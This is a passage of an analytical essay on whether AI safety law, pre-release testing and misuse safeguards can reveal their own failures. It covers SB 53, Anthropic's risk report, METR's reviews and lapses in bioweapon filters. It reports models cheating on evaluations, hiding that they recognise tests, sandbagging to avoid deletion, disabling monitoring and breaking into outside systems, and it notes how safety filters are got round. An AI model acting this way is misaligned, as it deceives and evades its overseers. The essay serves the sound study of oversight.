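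Improving the law can make the record look worse. If industry B detected 40% of its incidents instead of 10%, it would file an average of 0.8 reports a year, and the chance of a year with none would fall to 45%. A legislator who saw the first reports might conclude that AI had become more dangerous, when companies were only detecting more of the incidents.

There is some reason to expect detection to get worse instead. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own findings that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. If incidents doubled while the share detected halved, the number of reports would stay the same.

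To interpret the count, someone has to estimate one of the other quantities independently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Outsiders therefore already know that these incidents occurred, so if California's report shows none for the same period, the most likely explanation is that the legal definition excludes nearly everything. METR also wants companies to log all such incidents systematically. An inspector could then compare a company's log with the reports it filed and calculate the share reported. The log would not contain incidents the company missed, so estimating the share detected would require a different method, such as those aviation researchers use to estimate missing reports.

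Incident reports are more useful for their content than for their number. A regulator would learn more from one report describing how 1,200 agents found a way to communicate than from a count of 50 reports. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. With that information, a regulator may know which company to call but not have enough detail to learn why the safeguards failed.

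### The missing risk tiers

Outsiders can detect a broken promise much more easily when the company has published it. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own rules but requires it to follow them. OpenAI published its rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the precautions it takes.

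The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found none of these tiers in the documents that came with OpenAI's next major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times, with a possible penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices match the regulations. The Midas Project replies that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, which is what went wrong in July.

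Public documents were enough to make this allegation, because both the promise and the model documents were on OpenAI's website. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of the assessments that its framework calls for, so if OpenAI assigned the tiers, we would expect its reports to include them. If it didn't assign them, it seems not to have followed its framework. The law lets a company withhold sensitive details, but the company must normally describe what kind of thing it has withheld and why. Missing tiers are therefore much more likely from a company that neglected its framework than from one that followed it. OpenAI's best defence is that the older assessments did the same job under another name, which is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons but harder to accept for loss of control.

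This failure was visible because the promise was precise. If OpenAI had written only that it would "consider" loss of control "as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had nothing to look for. A law that enforces whatever companies write gives them a reason to write vaguely, and a vague framework can look compliant for years. OpenAI could also have put every model in tier one after a careless assessment, and outsiders could not have detected this without access to the tests.

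### Few whistleblowers, or many

Employees can sometimes see what the public and the state cannot. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a *covered employee* who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

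The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from the bill late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that such changes left too few people eligible. An engineer on another team who found an agent's escape notes might not qualify. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but a near miss may not break any law.

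The number of people a law protects could have a large effect on what the state learns. Suppose 100 people at a company know about a serious problem, and each protected person has a 5% chance of reporting it. If the law protects all 100, the chance of at least one report is 99.4%. If it protects only ten and the rest stay silent, the chance is 40%. These figures assume that people decide independently. Both would be lower if, for example, everyone feared the same manager.

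From 2027 the attorney general must publish yearly figures on these reports too, and they will be as hard to interpret as the incident counts. A year with no reports might mean that nothing was wrong, that employees used the internal channel and the company fixed the problem, or that employees were frightened or didn't know whether the law covered them. Many reports might come from a dangerous company or from one whose staff trust the process. Thirty reports might describe thirty problems or one, and the aggregated figures may not show which. Few reports are therefore weak evidence of safety, though even one report with documents attached can be strong evidence of danger if somebody with the power to act reads it.

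### Compliance, mechanism and outcome

The table shows how a failure of SB 53, or of a law like it, would come to light at each level.

| Level | Example of failure | Who would find out, and how | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: publication | A company omits something it promised to publish | Anyone who compares two public documents, within weeks | Visible |
| Compliance: reporting | A company knows of a reportable incident and doesn't file | An investigator with a subpoena, if one looks | Test-dependent |
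| Mechanism, with an outside victim | A serious incident falls outside the definition, or the developer misses it | The victim, if it notices | Visible |
| Mechanism, with no outside victim | The same | The developer, perhaps; the public by leak or chance | Late |
| Outcome | Companies file every report and the risk stays the same | Nobody | Silent |

The main defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence rather than safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, starts from the problem that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what they say. Over time legislators should learn enough to write better rules.

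This is a reasonable plan for a subject that nobody understands well, and the law has had some success with it. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because SB 53 had turned a company's stated intentions into public commitments. But the law is weaker at verification, partly because the legislature removed the audits. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports that companies send it, but that can't reveal incidents they don't report. Bonta used a subpoena to ask about OpenAI's other incidents and, by his account, still learned little. Critics of weak verification can fairly say that most of the verification in 2026 came from a hacked company, a nonprofit and a general consumer-protection law rather than from SB 53.

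The plan's supporters accept part of this. The Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes further, announcing recommendations for wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout a model's development. A wider definition of incidents would make some late failures visible, but it would not reveal incidents that companies fail to detect.

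Neither defenders nor critics of SB 53 can show whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. If companies report fewer loss-of-control incidents, they may have improved their security or lost the ability to see what their agents are doing. The closest thing to a test would be to ask the Office of Emergency Services, after a few years, which decisions the incident reports had changed, such as a rule it tightened, a warning it passed to other developers, or a release that a company postponed. If the law works as its defenders intend, there should be several. If the office could not name one after five years of receiving reports, that would be fairly strong evidence that the law was failing.

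## Can testing before release show that the testing itself has failed?

Even if OpenAI had published the risk tiers that the Midas Project found missing, nobody outside the company could have checked whether they were right. Their accuracy depends on the tests a company runs on a model before release, and a poor test can produce the same reassuring result as a good one.

Company safety frameworks grew out of "if-then commitments", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls them in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. It promises to have stronger safeguards ready if a model crosses one.

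A model would cross one of Anthropic's thresholds if automating AI research doubled the pace of progress from its rate before AI began to help. By then the company plans to have completed ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outsiders do when rewarded for reporting them.

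A framework like this can fail because the company moves a threshold, because the safeguards don't work, or because a test misses the capability. A moved threshold is easy to spot because readers can compare the old text with the new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company updated two of its thresholds, and Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. When a test misses a capability, there is no change in the text to find.

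### One success proves more than a hundred failures

Testers need only one successful break-in to show that a model can get into a well-defended server. A hundred failures don't rule it out. By the rule of three, the model could still succeed in up to 3% of attempts, so a thousand attempts by criminals might include 30 successes. Even that bound applies only to attempts like the testers' own, and an attacker might write better instructions, give the model better tools or let it work for a week instead of an hour.

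Successes need checking too, because models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. According to AISI, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If it had obtained the answer that way, a careless scorer would have credited it with a skill it hadn't shown. AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated detector misses some cases. It estimated how many the detector misses by running it on examples that people had already found.

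A test also becomes less informative once models get nearly everything right, because it can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, which it uses only internally, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

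In a newer test, CoBench, models must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, handles reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. That score leaves room for the test to show a future jump in ability, but at the recent rate of improvement, it may soon stop being useful too.

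### How a missed capability comes to light

A capability that the company's testers miss may still turn up later. Outside researchers may find a better way of prompting the model, and customers will try things no tester thought of. If neither group finds the capability, the first sign of it may be an incident.

Anthropic learned of some failures by searching its own records. After the attack on Hugging Face, it reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

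In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search found all four incidents again, which is fairly good evidence that few similar ones remain in those records. But Claude did the second round of reading, so the search may have missed kinds of incident that Claude tends not to recognise. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though a transcript of it existed. A missed capability is harder to find than missed behaviour, because no transcript shows what a model could have done if someone had asked differently.

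AISI caught a comparable problem sooner. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's usual safeguards disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the behaviour had occurred once in a thousand runs, it probably would not have appeared in any of the 43.

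A company may never learn of some capabilities that its tests missed. A criminal who discovers that a model can do something dangerous has good reason to keep quiet. The company may also replace the model within months, before anyone discovers the capability. And since Model 2 stays inside Anthropic, no customer will discover a capability its tests missed. In all these cases, the company's records show a model that passed its tests and did no harm, which will tend to increase the company's trust in the tests.

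### When the model recognises the test

The discussion so far has assumed that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Some tests measure what a model will do as well as what it can do. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research. A clean result is much weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

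In early 2026, AISI measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested and how often it said so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If both figures describe the same interactions, the model did not disclose its awareness in roughly 97% of the tests it recognised, compared with 85% for its predecessor. Checking transcripts for stated suspicion is therefore becoming a less reliable way to find out which results to distrust.

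By December AISI had a higher figure. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. That is a looser standard than correctly identifying a test. How often the model suspects a test during real work also matters, because a model that always did so would have no occasion to stop behaving well.

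Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour, at least in the laboratory. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a copy of an early Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. When researchers presented a coding task as a test for cheating, this model cheated significantly less, and its reasoning often included the explanation that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Before that training, the same change of wording made no significant difference to how much the model cheated.

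There is also some evidence of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. IAPS describes a model that worked out every correct answer and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. But CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 findings, says that models could underperform when prompted and that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. The two findings are compatible if the threat of deletion counts as a prompt. They show that models can sandbag when they have a reason to, but not how often they have one in ordinary testing.

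Suppose a safe model always behaves well, while a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Before the test, the model being evaluated has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

| Chance that the model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
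| 0% | 0.10 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 12% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 17% |
| 96% | 0.96 | 19% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

If a model never recognises that it is being tested, one clean test cuts the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 2%. If it recognises the test 80% of the time, a clean result barely lowers that chance. Misbehaviour would still be strong evidence of danger unless the model recognised the test every time.

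Running more tests helps if the model recognises each one as a test independently of the others. Ten clean tests, each with an 80% chance of being recognised, would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3%. If the tests share a feature that lets the model recognise either all of them or none, the chance stays at about 17%. These figures pessimistically assume that a dangerous model hides perfectly, and one that hid less well would be caught more often. But in March 2026 METR raised the concern that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

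A model might also behave worse if it believes it is in a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude had every reason to think the systems it was attacking were imaginary.

### Anthropic's case for a low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is the most elaborate attempt so far to draw a conclusion about catastrophe from evidence like this. Its 186 pages are about models as they stood on July 15, 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2. It covers three dangers: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

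A model is misaligned, roughly, if something in its workings that a reasonable and fully informed person would find clearly objectionable could influence what it does. The company describes eight ways in which this could lead to catastrophe. A model might alter the results of safety research, for example, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment,

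risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The next step in the argument is to estimate these quantities for misalignment the company knows about and misalignment it doesn't. The unknown kind is divided into *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears so rarely that training and testing could miss it.

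| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate of the danger | Would anyone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of what could go wrong. Claim 8 is that the risk from people or models deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

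Most of this depends on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's checks without leaving evidence. Anthropic has looked for dangerous misalignment and hasn't found it, but that is reassuring only if misaligned models would probably have left evidence. In the terms used earlier, claim 1 keeps the likelihood ratio of a clean record well below 1.

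Much of the evidence for claim 1 also comes from tests. Models did poorly when researchers asked them to reason opaquely or disguise their actions, but a model with strong covert capabilities might have done poorly on purpose. The argument still has some value, because a model would need considerable skill before it could fake incompetence at every relevant task, and earlier, weaker models offer some check on what to expect. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 did.

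Mowshowitz objects to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment because the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would misbehave in a great many real situations but appear to its developer to have a rare quirk or none.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for caution. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", though he knows of no strict definition of any of these terms. The company does revise its ratings in response to bad news. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it also downgraded its February verdict on biological weapons, in the company report that disclosed a gap in its misuse filters. In both cases, though, the news came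 from incidents or errors that someone happened to discover, not from the regular tests.

### METR's reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment in October and about automated research in November. Both times it agreed that the risk was low but doubted Anthropic's reasoning.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

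Akinai (2026), in the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access*, summarises the evaluators' reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They found the benchmark for covert capabilities a poor proxy for what it was meant to measure. Some real incidents also seemed to be cases of unknown, context-dependent misalignment, which weakened the argument that such cases were unlikely. Examples in the non-public version led them to think that internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

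A method that would probably return "low" whether or not the risk was low has a likelihood ratio near 1. On METR's account, the rating itself is therefore weak evidence, and most of the reassurance comes from the separate observation that the models couldn't yet do enough damage. That kind of argument can be very strong, as it is for the civil reactor that physically can't explode like a bomb. But it gets weaker with each new model as AI companies work to make their models more capable, and the tests that would show when it no longer holds have started to become less informative.

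For its second review, METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its research by somewhat less than a factor of two. The two organisations could disagree because the threshold depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can measure. Suppose a company is progressing 2.4 times as fast as it did before AI began to help. If extra staff and computing power alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the company is below the threshold. If they would have made it only 1.1 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of about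 2.2, and the company is above the threshold. Anthropic's index of capabilities showed the Mythos models several months ahead of the trend, but the company believed that AI assistance hadn't caused the jump.

Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of something far more extreme, in which automated research multiplies effective progress at least a thousandfold within a year. Crossing this threshold therefore wouldn't have meant that a catastrophe was close. But the warning is useful only if people can tell when models have crossed the threshold, and nearly four months after the date in question, a well-informed evaluator with access to internal data could say only that they plausibly had. Anthropic had promised safeguards by the time models reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to completing all of them, so they were already late if METR's suspicion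 is right.

Readers can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR released the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, a reasonable concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster. METR also found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

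The February report had raised similar problems. Its tests of research ability were already too easy, so its conclusion that the risk was very low relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR objected to the small sample and the wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use had by then given no sign that the model could automate research.

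In that case, release revealed what testing beforehand should have revealed. Finding out that way was safe because the model really was too weak to be dangerous, but it would have been a disaster with a dangerous model.

### Claims that nobody can verify or disprove

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it is too early to trust auditing much. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

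If no catastrophe happens next year, a risk rating of "low" will look right, but so would "medium". OpenAI's promise to assign every model a tier was much easier to check. Companies have trouble being as precise about how dangerous a model is, because nobody knows how to measure it.

Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists by proposing hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the investigators did a good job. She offers METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a partial example, since a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can.

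Cotra hoped readers would not have to take an evaluator's word, but the November assessment by METR, her own organisation, shows how hard that will be to avoid. Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors most of the evidence that would let an outsider check METR's judgement, so readers had to take METR's word for it.

### Planted flaws and rare answers

Researchers can measure how good testers are by planting a flaw for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorer used in training would reward, even where users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the aim, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

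This exercise gives a detection rate, which a clean test result does not, but the rate is very uncertain. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also knew they were looking for something, and routine testers may search less hard. In a later auditing game, AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Its researchers had trained some of the models to underperform, and the auditors could not reliably tell these from the others.

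However many exercises are run, people can plant only flaws they have thought of, using training methods they understand. Anthropic's claim 3 relies partly on the company's experience of deliberately creating misaligned models, whose misbehaviour was not subtle. A flaw that arises by itself might be subtler. A high detection rate for planted flaws is therefore necessary for trusting an audit but far from sufficient, while a low rate is strong evidence that the audit is inadequate.

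Another method addresses behaviour too rare to appear in a test of practical size. A model might answer thousands of questions safely before release, then give a dangerous answer among billions afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test question would produce the unwanted answer, even if that answer never appears. They then measure how the highest probability in a set grows as the set gets larger, and extend the pattern to larger sets.

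As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 100 million (10^8) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^4) chance. The exponent halved when the number of questions grew a hundredfold. If that pattern holds, the riskiest of a million questions will produce a dangerous answer one time in a hundred. A tester who only counted dangerous answers would probably see none in the first two sets and conclude that the model was safe. In the paper's experiments, forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as the researchers had tested.

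This improves on the counting methods that did not work for the software engineers, because it gets information from answers that never occurred. But it assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. Attackers choose their questions deliberately, so theirs may not, and a model that can detect tests might behave differently outside them. Still, a company that counts dangerous answers after release will know that its method has failed if they occur ten times as often as predicted.

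### Who checks the auditors?

Governments have started to involve outside auditors. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. Companies also promised to work with independent auditors and evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

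An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its framework is checking compliance, like the inspector who would have passed the 737 MAX. To find a failure in the mechanism, auditors have to question the tests themselves, and they need access to do that. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Akinai, with exceptions such as customer data and the internal design of its models. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may state publicly what access it actually had.

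*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also has only about 35 employees, far fewer than Anthropic. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and some of its funding traces back to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges adds that Anthropic, unlike a bank with its regulator, can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

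In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker instead describes METR as an independent nonprofit with no financial relationship to the company. METR's published work gives some support to both views. A compliant auditor would be unlikely to say that the company's evidence was far from adequate, or that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. Yet all the reviews of Anthropic described here ultimately agreed with its conclusion about catastrophic risk. A compliant auditor would have agreed, but so would an honest one if the risk was low, so the agreement is weak evidence about METR's independence.

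Depending on developers for payment will be a bigger problem for commercial auditors. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture for similar work and pays it directly, because the pooled or government funding Anthropic would prefer doesn't exist yet. Comparing companies would help, because an auditor could see whether one developer's tests found problems that another's missed. METR tried this in a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four took part voluntarily, so a company that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

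## Which safeguards against misuse and theft can fail without anyone knowing?

If tests before release show that a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer can still sell access to it, as long as filters block dangerous requests and security measures prevent theft of the model. The people both safeguards are meant to stop don't want to attract attention, so they have no reason to report a failure, and the company may see nothing unusual.

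### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with *blocking classifiers*, which are filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August 2026, it disclosed that until April of that year the filters had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. Anthropic concedes that someone looking for help with a weapon could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

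A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the filters would have flagged. In its February risk report, published while both were off, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" without considering the contractor platforms, so the rating would have been the same whether their filters were on or off.

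Someone could have noticed the gap sooner. When Anthropic later searched the old conversations, it found 1,197 that looked high-risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. A working filter would presumably have caught many of these, perhaps a hundred a month, so even one month without a flag should have looked very suspicious. But to notice this, someone would have had to count the flags from these platforms separately and know roughly how many to expect. A daily test message of a kind the filter always blocks would have exposed the gap on the first day.

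Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it had kept the transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 62 conversations, not counting those from the company's own teams and from red-teaming. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been for either good or bad purposes.

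This is good evidence, but its strength depends on the share of dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 would flag. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 if it flags 90% of them, and 0.5, which is weaker evidence, if it flags half. The red-teaming could be used to estimate that share, because the testers were posing as attackers. If they held 400 conversations about biological weapons, the search caught nearly all of them, but if they held 4,000, it caught fewer than one in ten. Real attackers might write more discreetly than testers, though, so the share could be lower for them.

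Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), part of its reasoning is that useful help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained conversation, and most of these exchanges were short. Mowshowitz is less sure, because an attacker might be stuck on one specific problem that a single exchange could solve.

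The company has since revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference seems right, and it arguably matters more than the 62 transcripts, because overlooking a missing filter for eleven months is evidence of how well the company checks its other safeguards.

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure in the contractor platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but took longer to find out.

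### What hired attackers find

Companies also pay outsiders to attack their filters. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through every level. AISI, a government tester, reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but its experts needed minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These filters make misuse slower and harder, but they don't stop the most skilled people.

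Mowshowitz noticed in Anthropic's August report that AISI seemed much better at finding new weaknesses than the company's other channels. If so, a month in which the bounty programme finds nothing is weak evidence that the filters are sound. Bounty hunters may find nothing because the filters are good, because the reward is too small, or because the best hunters have other jobs.

More bounty hunters would not have discovered the gap on the contractor platforms, where the company had forgotten to install the filter, because they were attacking it in places where it was running. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the filters, he would think it quite possible that they had literally gone around them.

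### What a threat report can count

Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 combined filters with monitoring after the fact, access controls and a threat intelligence team, which investigates suspicious accounts. The team's latest publication, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them involved biology. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in those five cases meant any harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

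In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

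This is displacement, and Anthropic normally could not see it, because a blocked user who never asks again may have given up or gone to a competitor. Anthropic found out in this case because the platform's developers had used Claude to write much of the software. The company that received the displaced requests might not have known there was anything to look for.

A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept this work on its weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In two other cases, the filters did little to impede researchers working on venoms and toxins. The filter worked as designed, since Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes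 that in such areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

Readers can't estimate the rate of misuse from these cases, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel and says they aren't typical. Anthropic can count the requests it blocked and the accounts it banned, but not the misuse it failed to recognise. A rise in the number of cases next year would be as hard to interpret as a rise in California's incident reports.

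Anthropic came closer to a measurement when it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Since the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, Anthropic could repeat it and compare the results. The search would still miss anyone whose connection to such an institution was well hidden.

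It would also miss conversations that no longer exist. Some customers use Claude under *zero data retention*, which means Anthropic doesn't keep what they write, and part of the covert platform's traffic was hidden this way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Customers with confidential data have good reason to dislike this. Thirty days is also short compared with the failures described here. If Anthropic had kept the contractors' transcripts for only 30 days, its review could have covered about one month of the eleven.

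### A theft that leaves the original behind

SecurityWeek points out that advanced attackers can copy a model's weights without altering the original file, so that nobody knows about the theft. Whoever has the stolen weights then has what the think tank RAND calls a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", because the filters and monitoring remain on the company's servers.

The best time to catch such a theft is while the copying is under way. Anthropic lists ten security controls, several of which make copying slower or more conspicuous. Two people must approve access to the weights, the network limits how much data can leave, and a central system watches for unusual activity. If the file were two terabytes, cutting the transfer rate from 100 megabytes a second to one would stretch the copying from under six hours to 23 days, giving the monitors a hundred times as long to notice. Outsiders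 can't judge how well these controls work, because Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six.

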